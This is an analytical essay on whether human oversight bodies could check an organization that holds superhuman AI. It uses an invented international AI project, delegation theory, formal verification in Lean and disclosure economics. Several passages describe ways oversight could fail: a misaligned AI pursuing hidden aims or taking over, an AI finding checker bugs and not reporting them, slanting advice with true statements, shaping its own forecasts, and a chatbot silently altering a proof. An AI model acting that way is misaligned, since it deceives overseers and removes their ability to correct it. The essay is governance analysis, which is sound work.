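# Whether human oversight bodies could check an organization wielding superhuman AI

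## What oversight bodies do and what superhuman AI would change

Oversight bodies are groups of people with a mandate to examine what a powerful organization does, such as inspection panels, ombudsmen, auditors and parliamentary assemblies. Many international organizations answer to at least one. Members of these bodies read files, question staff, hear complaints and report to people who can act. They rarely know as much about the work as the people they watch, a difficulty overseers have always had to cope with. It would be far greater if the organization had superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts across most of the intellectual work that matters to the organization and its overseers. Whether human overseers could still check such an organization (the "overseen body") is an open question. It matters most for proposals to build very advanced AI in a single international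 project, because such a project would concentrate a great deal of power in one place.

### Oversight as delegation

Political scientists usually treat oversight as a problem of delegation, in which one party, the principal, hands a task to another, the agent. Voters are principals when they elect a legislature, and member states are principals when they found an international organization. Because the agent works on the matter every day and the principal does not, the agent learns things about its own conduct that the principal cannot see. An agent with aims of its own can exploit this information asymmetry, for example to hide a failure or stretch its mandate. Principals respond by appointing someone else to watch the agent, but the watchers are also agents, with limits and temptations of their own.

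Scholars disagree about how well oversight works even when everyone involved is human. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, described two camps. One assumes that bureaucrats will systematically use their expertise to mislead legislators, and concludes that to delegate is to abdicate. The other points to how much oversight legislators carry out, and assumes that it is enough. Both camps had in mind human officials, whose advantage came from training and time on the job. A legislature can offset part of that advantage by hiring experts. An advantage from AI might be harder to offset. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, warns that the relation could invert, with the agent understanding the principal far better than the principal understands the agent.

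*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) supplied the standard names for the two ways overseers can look for violations. In police-patrol oversight, they search routinely on their own initiative. In fire-alarm oversight, they wait for complaints, whistleblowers or press reports before investigating.

### Four kinds of oversight body

An inspection panel investigates whether an organization broke its own rules. The World Bank, which lends to governments for development projects, has had one since 1993. Under the World Bank (2025) resolution, the panel has three members of different nationalities, who serve a single five-year term and may not work for the Bank afterwards. It is mainly a fire-alarm body, because a case normally begins when two or more people complain that the Bank's failure to follow its policies has harmed them or is likely to. The inspectors may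 then see all relevant records and question any staff who might have information.

However, these bodies cannot give orders to the organizations they oversee. Under the World Bank Inspection Panel's *Mandate and Procedures*, the panel cannot investigate until the Bank's executive directors approve, and it needs a borrowing country's consent to visit. The panel then reports whether the Bank complied, but management, the party under investigation, drafts the remedy. The panel may comment on whether management properly consulted the people affected, and the directors may later ask it to verify that management did what it promised, but they may not ask its opinion of the rest of the plan.

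Even this arrangement is changing. In June 2026 the World Bank Group's boards approved a merger of the panel with its sister bodies into a single mechanism under one head, though the World Bank (2026) has kept the existing bodies working under their old mandates for now. The boards voted before the new body had a policy framework. In Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026), Danny Bradlow of the University of Pretoria argues that the investigating unit can be independent only if the board appoints it and management has no say over its operations. The independence of human overseers is thus already disputed, even where AI is not involved.

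An ombudsman takes up complaints about bad administration. The European Ombudsman, whom members of the European Parliament elect, can also open an inquiry on her own initiative without prior authorization, under the statute that the European Parliament (2021) adopted. The office therefore combines fire-alarm and police-patrol oversight. EU institutions must give her the information she requests for an inquiry. To see classified files, she must establish a need to know, and her staff need clearance for the more sensitive grades. They normally read the material on the institution's premises. Officials must answer her questions, but they speak on behalf of their institution. Her findings lead to recommendations. The institution has three months to reply, and if it refuses, she can send a special report to Parliament, according to the European Parliament's *The European Ombudsman*.

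Auditors examine whether an organization raised and spent its money lawfully and managed it soundly. They work from records and, where necessary, visits, and much of their work is routine monitoring. Under the UN Board of Auditors' *Rules of Procedure* (2005), the United Nations' external auditors are independent of management and take no instructions from any individual member state. They may not sell other services to the organizations they audit, and they must base their conclusions only on audit evidence. Their reports go to the General Assembly, whose members decide what to do about them.

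A parliamentary assembly brings political weight more than expertise. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) consists of legislators from the council's 46 member states. According to PACE's *The powers of the Assembly*, presidents and prime ministers who address it must take questions on any subject, and the 46 governments must jointly answer its recommendations. It elects the council's secretary general but cannot pass binding laws. A smaller group scrutinizes Europol, the EU's police agency. Its members come from national parliaments and the European Parliament, and it meets twice a year, according to the European Parliament's *Europol Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group*. According to Spain's lower house, the Congreso de los Diputados, the group can request documents from Europol and draw up conclusions.

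Each of these bodies can establish facts or demand reasons, but none can order the organization it watches to stop, so somebody else has to act.

### An invented example

Consider an organization called the Joint AI Project. It is invented. Twenty member states pay for it and send representatives to its governing board, and a director runs it. The project's staff train and operate a superhuman AI, which does much of the research, writes most of the internal reports and drafts the replies to outsiders' questions. Three bodies watch the project: a five-person inspection panel, an ombudsman, and a 25-member assembly committee of parliamentarians from the member states. Real proposals for a joint project exist, among them Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). (Forethought is a research group. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is its term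 for AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people can do, and do it more cheaply.)

Suppose a budget negotiator for one member state notices that the director keeps anticipating her government's position. She suspects he has used the project's AI to read her colleagues' private messages, and she complains to the inspection panel.

### The five steps of a check

For the complaint to lead anywhere, the inspectors and the people they report to have to complete five steps.

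1. Obtain information. The inspectors need the director's instructions to the AI, the logs of what it did, and the names of staff who knew. A director can obstruct them here without telling a single lie, by classifying a file or answering slowly. Around a third of the European Ombudsman's inquiries each year concern a lack of information or a refusal to provide it, by the European Parliament's account.

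2. Understand it. Having the logs is of little use if nobody on the panel can follow them. A World Bank inspector who knows nothing about dams can read up on dams or consult an engineer. It is much less clear whom the project's inspectors could consult about reasoning that no human expert can reproduce.

3. Judge it independently. The inspectors must reach a view of their own. The World Bank's rules protect that independence against the ordinary threats, which are careers and loyalties: former staff must wait two years before joining the panel, and there is no job at the Bank to hope for afterwards. Those rules offer no protection against an AI that is very good at changing people's minds.

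4. Decide in time. World Bank managers have 21 business days to answer a complaint, and the panel has 21 more to recommend an investigation. If the complainants and the borrower then opt for mediation, the investigation can wait for a year, or eighteen months if both agree. Dams are slow to build, so the delay may be tolerable. An AI project could have replaced the system in question several times over by then.

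5. Impose a consequence. Somebody must be able to dismiss the director, cut off the money or shut down the AI, and the order must take effect.

A failure at any step can undo the work done at the others. Publicity helps a little at the last step, because exposure can hurt even when no formal penalty follows. PACE has no power to punish officials, yet it credits its reports on torture in secret prisons in Europe with helping to prompt national and international inquiries. But the reports had to be right, and somebody with power still had to act on them.

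The steps also need different fixes. More inspectors might help a board read the logs but would not help it enforce its decisions. A legal right to every document helps a board obtain information but may make that information harder to understand, because a project with superhuman AI can produce documents far faster than five people can read them.

### Misuse by leaders and AI with aims of its own

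The Joint AI Project could go wrong in two ways. The director may tell the AI to do things he has no right to do, and the AI may obey. Or the AI may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims the project's leaders did not choose and may not know about. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) includes both dangers in its list of possible outcomes. Misaligned AI could take over, or a company's chief executive could outwit the board, collude with it, or start ignoring it once the company has AGI. Forethought makes the second point about private companies and expects that meaningful control by several governments would reduce the risk of autocracy. The director of a public project could still try the same thing.

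The two dangers need different checks. When a leader misuses an obedient AI, there is a person to dismiss, and there may be a log of the order and colleagues who saw it. The AI might also provide useful evidence, unless the leader has instructed it not to. When the AI is misaligned, the leader may know as little about the problem as the inspectors do. His answers to their questions would then be sincere but wrong, and replacing him would not fix the AI. Any records the AI keeps are also suspect. In this situation the leader should be the inspectors' ally, and they most need a way to test the AI's behavior and switch it off.

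Abuse by the director and misalignment in the AI can look the same from outside for a long time. If the inspectors find the private messages among the project's files, the director can reply, perhaps truthfully, that the AI collected them without his asking. The panel would have to work out which danger it faced before it could recommend a remedy, and a wrong guess would leave either an abusive director in his post or a misaligned AI running.

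### Superhuman and decisive AI

An AI can outperform individual experts in nearly every field without giving its holder the power to defy the world. If other governments and companies have AI of similar strength, they can check the holder's claims and resist its demands. Decisive AI is superhuman AI so far ahead of everyone else's that its holder could overcome outside opposition. Forethought uses the related term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. It suggests the holder might, for example, disarm every other military without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from developing comparable AI. Forethought presents this as speculative. How likely it is depends on how fast AI improves once it speeds up its own development, how long the acceleration lasts, and whether it all happens in one project.

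As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems are better than individual experts in some fields, most clearly in parts of mathematics, and worse in others. They are not yet superhuman across most intellectual work. They are also far from giving any one company a decisive advantage, because several companies have systems of broadly similar strength.

The two levels of AI threaten different steps. Superhuman AI mainly makes the first four harder for inspectors: obtaining information, understanding it, judging it independently, and finishing in time. It may also help a director avoid a penalty, but the 20 member states still have their courts, police and armies, so someone can probably act if the panel establishes what happened. Decisive AI puts the fifth step directly in doubt, because even if the panel's report were flawless, there might be no one who could make the director comply.

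Other countries might restrain a single government's project by threatening war or by withholding parts needed to make chips. Forethought thinks this is less likely with a multilateral project, because its members would have more combined military and economic power and might control the whole chip supply chain. A broader membership therefore leaves fewer strong states outside to resist the project, so more depends on the panel, the ombudsman and the committee.

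It is therefore more useful to ask which of the five steps of oversight would stop working, and at what gap in ability, than to ask whether human oversight as a whole can survive superhuman AI. A reasonable test of whether oversight still works is whether the outcome depends on what the organization did. If an honest director and one who spies would receive the same report from the panel, or if both would keep their jobs whatever the report said, oversight has stopped working, even if the inspectors still meet and publish on schedule.

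## Whether overseers can judge work they could not do themselves

Legislators already oversee people who know much more than they do. Few members of parliament could forecast inflation or design a vaccine trial, but parliaments question central bankers and health officials, and sometimes catch their mistakes. On an optimistic view, superhuman AI would only widen a knowledge gap that overseers have long dealt with. Whether that is right depends on how they deal with it now, and central banks offer the most developed example.

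### How legislators oversee central bankers

Since 1997 the Bank of England has set British interest rates without needing ministers' approval. The government sets an inflation target, currently 2 percent a year, and the Bank decides how to meet it. If inflation strays more than one percentage point from the target, the governor must write an open letter to the finance minister explaining how long inflation will take to return to it. The Bank also publishes the minutes of its rate decisions, and its officials testify to committees of both houses of Parliament, according to the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Making an independent Bank of England work better* (2023). The Commons committee questions every new member of the group that sets rates.

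Legislators can use these tools without being able to do a central banker's job. Inflation peaked at 11.1 percent in 2022, according to Bloomberg News' *UK Lawmakers Urge 5-Yearly BOE Review After Inflation ‘Errors’*, and legislators needed no expertise to see that the Bank had missed its 2 percent target. The Office for National Statistics calculates the figure, so the Bank cannot improve its record by changing how inflation is measured. Working out why the Bank missed its target does take expertise, but legislators can get it from others. The Lords committee had a specialist adviser, heard from outside economists and included a former governor of the Bank, Mervyn King. It concluded that the Bank had relied too much on inadequate forecasting models and that central bankers had been too alike in their views.

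This oversight has weaknesses. The commentator Martin Wolf told the committee that he did not see anyone producing detailed, credible analysis of the Bank's decisions. Two other witnesses complained that the Bank's internal watchdogs came close to assessing their own work. The committee also had to repeat an earlier request for the unpublished contract under which taxpayers cover the Bank's losses on its bond purchases. In Parallel Parliament's *Bank of England (Economic Affairs Committee Report) Debate* (2024), Lord Macpherson warned that parliamentary accountability too often descends into "cheap point-scoring". But these are failures of effort, access and attention, and Parliament could fix most of them with more time and staff. The committee proposed a review every five years, supported by experts.

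More staff would help the Joint AI Project's inspectors much less, because nobody they could hire would ever have done what its AI does.

### Rost's argument that the checks would fail together

Rost takes central banks as a baseline and asks what would happen if the gap were far wider. He thinks theories of government tacitly assume "cognitive comparability", a rough parity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. He examines what happens without it along six dimensions, applying each first to a human institution.

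- Legitimacy: can people assess the reasons given for the power that someone exercises over them? Rost's example is a Wisconsin case from 2016 about COMPAS, a commercial program that scored defendants' risk of reoffending.
- Accountability: must the institution explain itself, and does it suffer if it performs badly? Central banks mostly pass.
- Corrigibility: can people correct the institution or shut it down? Rome gave its dictators a six-month limit, and Cincinnatus resigned as soon as he had dealt with the crisis.
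- Non-domination: can people contest what the institution does, even when it happens to treat them well? Courts, governments and a parliament can all check the European Commission, though critics think too little political contest takes place.
- Subsidiarity: does the institution stick to tasks that more local bodies cannot do? In 2012 twelve national parliaments objected to a draft EU law on these grounds. The Commission withdrew it, but denied that their objections were the reason.
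- Institutional resilience: does the wider system cope when the institution fails? Financial regulators did badly on this in 2008.

Rost then imagines a superhuman AI with official authority over one defined area of public life. He finds structural failures on four dimensions. He thinks better institutional design might repair two, subsidiarity and resilience, but that legitimacy and non-domination would need new political theory. He classes the problems with accountability and corrigibility as dependent on technical progress, although he concedes that this label may understate the accountability problem.

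His analysis of accountability matters most for inspectors. He divides it into transparency (outsiders can see what the institution does), answerability (it must justify itself to them) and sanctionability (they can impose consequences). In a central bank, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. A governor who publishes little still has to face a committee, and one who evades the committee's questions may not get a second term.

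Rost argues that radical asymmetry would weaken all three safeguards at once, because each depends on the overseers' ability to evaluate performance for themselves. Suppose the Joint AI Project hands its inspectors every log. They cannot follow the logs, so transparency gains them little. They question the director, but cannot tell a good explanation from a bad one. The governing board still has the legal power to dismiss him, but does not know whether it should. Rost finds that legitimacy and non-domination depend on the same ability to evaluate performance.

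How often this would happen depends on whether the AI's reasoning is opaque or incomprehensible. Reasoning is opaque when people lack the tools or the permission to see it. COMPAS used simple calculations, but it was opaque because its developer claimed a trade secret. The court could not compel disclosure and required only warnings to judges. Reasoning is incomprehensible when people could see all of it and still not follow it. Better tools for examining AI systems might fix opacity but would not fix incomprehensibility. Rost expects incomprehensibility to be the norm, arguing that an AI restricted to reasoning people can follow would lose much of the advantage that made it worth using.

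### Gaps in the argument

Rost writes about an AI that itself holds authority, whereas the Joint AI Project is an organization that owns an AI. This helps the project's overseers somewhat. Rost notes that replacing personnel has no equivalent when the agent is not a person. The project, however, has a director whom the board can question and dismiss, although the board still needs to know when to do so.

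Rost assumes a single AI because that is the simplest case, but he accepts that several AIs with different goals might check one another. They could expose each other's errors, for instance by debating in front of a human judge. Rost thinks this would matter most for resilience and non-domination, but it could matter just as much for accountability, since a second AI might restore some of the independent judgement he expects inspectors to lose.

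It is harder to say where bounded asymmetry ends. Rost says there is no sharp threshold. He calls a gap radical once overseers can no longer evaluate the agent well enough to keep the usual safeguards working. That definition makes it nearly a truism that the safeguards fail under radical asymmetry. Rost offers no way to measure whether a particular gap is radical, so that question remains open. He does answer a different charge of circularity, that a framework built from democratic theory was bound to rule out government by a superhuman AI. His reply, that the framework leads to varied verdicts on human institutions, is fair but does not locate the threshold.

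There may be no single threshold beyond which overseers cannot judge an organization's work. Legislators could tell that inflation was above target without knowing how to bring it down. Inspectors might likewise be far outmatched on one question about the project but able to answer another. Rost makes a related point when he suggests limiting a superhuman AI to areas where people can judge it by results. He also warns that a very capable AI could influence the measures people use to judge it.

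### Checking can be easier than producing

Overseers can judge work they could not have done themselves when an answer is much easier to check than to find. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some trial and error, but checking that 83 times 97 is 8,051 takes one multiplication, however brilliant or untrustworthy the person who proposed the answer. With numbers hundreds of digits long, the search can be beyond the best computers, while the check is still trivial.

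Not all work is easier to check than to do. To confirm that a chess move is the best available, a checker may have to analyze the position about as deeply as the player did. The argument therefore needs a case in which the check worked despite a very wide gap in ability, and mathematicians got one in November 2026.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step. Alpöge released no readable paper with it, explaining that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its main library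 certified the proof as correct.

The first was an exact statement that other people had written. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, already contained a precise version of the hypothesis that every zero of a certain function, apart from the negative even numbers, has real part one half. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described that work in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* 16 months before the proof appeared, and specialists had vetted the wording. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers put this statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

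The second was a small trusted checker. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a compact program called the kernel does this checking. The proof can be trusted even if the rest of the software, including any AI that helped write the proof, is wrong or malicious, as long as the kernel rejects every invalid step.

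Finally, nobody had to trust Alpöge, Claude or Anthropic, because people could compile the code themselves, and dozens did. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a check of all 175,187 files on university servers. The check showed that the results rested only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written checker also found no errors. Rubinstein published the scripts so that others could repeat the work.

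Mathematicians knew the proof was valid before they had a readable account of why it worked. Rubinstein's own guide to the argument, a 265-page draft written with the help of several AI systems, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen claims and does not fully prove any of them. In a milder precedent, Johan Commelin led a team that verified a difficult proof by Peter Scholze without fully understanding it, according to a Lean (2026) presentation.

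This is evidence against the idea that people must understand work to evaluate it. But it settled only whether a given statement was true. Mathematicians could not have used any checker to find out whether Anthropic had held back a different result, or why it published when it did.

In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects that believing a theorem because Lean accepted it is still basically an appeal to authority. That is true, but most readers of a conventional proof also rely on somebody else's judgement. With Lean, they can rely on a public tool that the author's rivals can also run. For an oversight body, this would be a large improvement on relying on the director.

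### How a computer check can mislead

The checker may have a flaw. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug, as Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). A week-old version of the main independent checker also accepted it, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers fixed the kernel within an hour of receiving a clear report. An AI that wanted to deceive its overseers would have good reason to search for such bugs and might not report the ones it found.

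Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers. By October, Lean shipped with four besides its own, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). Two of them come with mathematical proofs that their checking method is sound. Claude wrote the first of these two checkers and its proof under close human supervision. People can thus use AI to strengthen the tools that check AI. The new checkers do not yet scale to the largest libraries under discussion, which would exceed a billion lines.

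People can also check the wrong statement. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and is false. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's version accidentally allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would never accept a proof of it, but a careless reader could mistake it for the real theorem. An expert can spot the slip in two lines, but a recent formal version of a famous classification theorem in algebra depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. He also looked at 290 results that OpenAI had released with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but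 someone who saw only that code was attached might have assumed so.

Even when a check is correct and covers the right statement, the explanation that comes with it may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a chatbot a true claim about a cubic expression with a faulty argument for it, and asked for that argument in Lean. The chatbot corrected the mistake without saying so and returned a valid proof. They also compared OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with its Lean version and found different estimates and different reasoning in places. They say the Lean code cannot show that the written proof is right, but they do not say the written proof is wrong. A director could likewise give inspectors a verified result and an invented account of how the project got it.

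Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program could resolve the ambiguities in every mathematical text. People can still agree on what a particular sentence means, as they did with the Riemann hypothesis. But the rules of an international project are usually much vaguer than mathematics, and a phrase such as "for the project's purposes" has no agreed formal version.

### Which claims an oversight body could check this way

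Inspectors can check some facts almost as exactly as a mathematical proof, without understanding how the AI thinks. They can add up the Joint AI Project's payments and compare the total with its banks' records. If officials must approve orders with digital signatures, which nobody can feasibly forge without the official's secret key, inspectors can establish who authorized an action. They can also test which AI model ran. A short calculation turns the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, into a fingerprint that changes if any weight changes, and inspectors can compare this fingerprint with a list of approved models.

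A Lean proof contains everything needed to judge it, but a payment ledger or computer log is only evidence about events elsewhere, and it may be false or incomplete. A valid signature shows that someone used the director's key, but it could have been an assistant. A matching fingerprint covers only the computers that the inspectors know about. These checks work best when somebody other than the director keeps the record, just as the statistics office rather than the Bank measures inflation.

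The negotiator's complaint shows the limit of such checks. If the director signed an order to read her colleagues' messages, the panel can verify the signature and has most of its case. If he instead told the AI to prepare him for the budget talks, and the AI decided to read the messages, the panel has to determine what he intended and knew. Courts often infer intent from conduct, so this is not hopeless. But the inspectors must weigh explanations and notice what does not fit, an ability Rost expects them to lose. The director may also have had the AI's help in preparing his answers.

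Slanted advice is even harder to check. If the AI recommends one of three sites for a new data center in a memo where every sentence is true, the inspectors could verify each sentence and still not know whether the AI had picked its facts to favor the director's home country. Omissions are also hard to detect, because there is no complete list of what the memo should have contained. Numbering log entries in an unbroken sequence would expose a deletion, but not an event that nobody logged. To judge the project's strategy, the inspectors would have to compare it with alternatives that perhaps only the AI could work out.

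Forecasts fall in between. If the project must file its predictions with the panel in advance, the inspectors can later score them against independent figures. Legislators judge a central bank this way. The method has the weakness Rost identifies, which is that an AI with enough influence over events could help its own forecasts come true.

Member states can make some questions checkable by writing better rules. Five inspectors can test almost nothing if the rule is "The project must use AI responsibly", but they can repeat a test every week if it is "The project may run only models whose fingerprints the board has approved". However, a director who knows which claims the inspectors can check may cheat elsewhere, while a run of clean results reassures everyone. Mechanical checks are therefore likely to be good at catching unauthorized actions and poor at catching misuse of powers the director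 legitimately holds.

| How overseers can check it | Claim about the Joint AI Project | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanically, against exact records | Spending matched the budget | Payments outside the accounts; poor value |
| Mechanically, against exact records | The director approved this order | Someone else using his key |
| Mechanically, against exact records | Only approved models ran | Computers hidden from the inspectors |
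| Later, by results | The AI's forecast was sound | Luck; the AI's own influence on events |
| By human judgement | The director meant no harm | A well-prepared false account |
| By human judgement | The advice was balanced | A slant built from true statements |
| By human judgement | The memo left out nothing important | Facts that nobody recorded |
| By human judgement | The strategy was the best available | Alternatives that no person can work out |

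## Dependence on what the organization discloses

An oversight body gets most of what it examines from the organization it is examining, which usually has some choice about what to send. An inspector can verify the signature on an order, for example, only if she has the order. The Joint AI Project's director could therefore pass every check the inspectors run while withholding the damaging files. Economists have worked out conditions under which someone in his position will hand over even bad news, but an AI project may not meet them.

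### Why silence can give bad news away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied sellers who know how good their product is when buyers do not. The sellers can withhold evidence of quality but cannot fake it. Both concluded that nearly all sellers would disclose, because buyers would assume the worst about any who kept quiet.

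The same reasoning applies to the project. Suppose its staff have tested the AI for dangerous behavior, and the result is a risk score of 0, 50 or 100, each equally likely. The inspectors know that a result exists and could recognize a fake. The director wants them to think the risk is as low as possible, and he may refuse to show them the score.

If directors never showed their scores, the inspectors would assume the average, 50. A director with a score of 0 would then gain by showing it. Once directors with a 0 do so, a refusal must mean 50 or 100, which average 75, so a director with a 50 gains by showing his score too. That leaves only directors with a 100, so the inspectors should treat any refusal as a 100, and a director with that score gains nothing by hiding it. Economists call this unraveling.

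Unraveling would let a weak oversight body learn a great deal without searching anything. Its members would only have to know that the evidence exists, be able to verify it, and be willing to assume the worst when they do not get it. People often fail to assume the worst, even in simple experiments. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that players who received no report were not suspicious enough, so other players gained by withholding bad results. Inspectors who answer to twenty governments might be even more reluctant to announce that a missing file proves the worst.

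### When the organization may have nothing to show

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) dropped the assumption that the evidence always exists. Suppose there are twelve projects, only half of which have a test result, and a director without a result cannot prove that he has none. Of the six projects with results, two have a risk score of 0, two have 50 and two have 100. The true risks of the other six have the same spread. The directors with scores of 0 and 50 disclose them. The two with scores of 100 stay silent, and outsiders cannot tell them apart from the six without results.

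The inspectors now face eight projects whose directors have stayed silent. The average risk of these projects is 62.5, so the inspectors should assume 62.5 for each. Directors with a 50 still prefer to disclose, since 50 is better than 62.5. The estimate is right on average, but it makes the two projects whose directors are hiding a 100 look 37.5 points safer than they are. It also casts suspicion on six directors who are hiding nothing.

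A guilty director gains more from silence when his excuse, that he has no result to report, is more believable. If p is the probability that a project has a result, the inspectors should respond to silence with an estimate of (150 − 50p)/(3 − 2p), which is 87.5 at p = 0.9 and about 52 at p = 0.1. Member states can therefore make silence more informative by requiring the project to run particular tests and keep particular records. Without these requirements, a director who fears a result can avoid running the test and truthfully tell the inspectors that he has no evidence.

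Superhuman AI could raise or lower p. An organization that can search all its files in an afternoon has less excuse for not knowing what is in them. But its AI might also be able to predict which tests would turn out badly, so the director could skip those.

A director may also have a legitimate reason to stay silent. Verrecchia (1983), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, showed that when disclosure is costly, for instance because it helps competitors, some organizations with fairly good news will withhold it. Outsiders then cannot tell these organizations from those with bad news.

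Statements that inspectors cannot verify carry less information than evidence they can, as Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission*. If the director wants the lowest possible estimate and nobody can check what he says, he will call every risk low, and the inspectors will learn nothing. They learn more if his interests are closer to theirs. In a standard version of the model, the risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the director wants the inspectors to believe a figure 10 points below the truth. He can then credibly convey only whether the risk is above or below 70. If he wants them to believe a figure more than 25 points too low, he can credibly convey nothing.

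### What METR saw and what the public saw

The models have two parties, but an organization can also show its evidence to a few outsiders and keep it from everyone else. Anthropic did this in 2026 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, which wanted to measure how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and AI use. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR still got more than it had expected, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

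METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising. Its main statistical estimate, which used a composite of benchmark scores, was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

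Readers can do little to narrow that range themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions and reveal whether they depended on redacted material. METR also listed the evidence it could not discuss. Bot Mutiny says this evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR thus learned much more than an outsider normally would, but other outsiders now have to rely on its judgement.

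Anthropic also dropped a planned check partway through. METR had meant to examine how the company divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. Readers can infer little about that division from the missing check. Anthropic presumably knows the rough division, which by the logic of unraveling is a reason to suspect an unflattering one, but a company with a flattering division might also keep it private for commercial reasons. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives information about compute as an example of what is commercially sensitive.

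METR's access revealed a difference between the public and private versions of the risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, was less definite, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. Using numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

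The difference mattered because, as Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a threshold if AI plausibly caused it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public sentence was compatible with a figure of 1.97, so a fact-checker would have passed it. A director with superhuman AI could have it draft every report to his overseers this carefully.

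Two weeks before the November assessment, METR had published a review done on much weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto it altogether, but did neither. The November assessment did have redactions, but its reviewers had seen far more that was worth redacting, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of which review was more open.

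Outsiders can check an organization's claims better when they have their own evidence. Anthropic had argued in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. That evidence came partly from a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion anyway, because its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating a key field supported it. METR had this evidence because Anthropic had released the model. If the Joint AI Project kept its strongest AI for internal use, outsiders would have no public experience to compare with its account.

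### The case for publishing the evidence

Anthropic told METR that it made the November redactions to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would presumably help rivals. But readers cannot tell whether a particular redaction was necessary without seeing what it covers. A joint international project could give the same reason, and might add that publication would help hostile states.

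In September, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, made the case for disclosure in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague for anyone to verify, so investigators should concentrate on producing concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Cotra sees three benefits. Companies could learn each other's safety methods well enough to copy them. Scientists outside the industry, who would be harmed by a catastrophe but gain less from haste, could help set standards. And outsiders could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones.

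The last benefit matters most for an oversight body. If the project's inspection panel published only a verdict, the member states could not tell whether the panel was careful, lazy or captured. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable and that readers will still have to trust evaluators not to lie outright. The aim is for readers not to have to trust the evaluators' scientific judgement as well.

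The November assessment fell well short of that standard, but it was still useful. Cotra concluded from the public version, without having seen the unredacted one, that Anthropic had crossed its threshold. An expert could therefore form an independent view from what was left after redaction, though it is less clear that a parliamentarian could.

METR noted that its willingness to criticize redactions publicly could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator that needs a company's permission has to keep the company willing, whereas a treaty could give the project's inspectors a right of entry.

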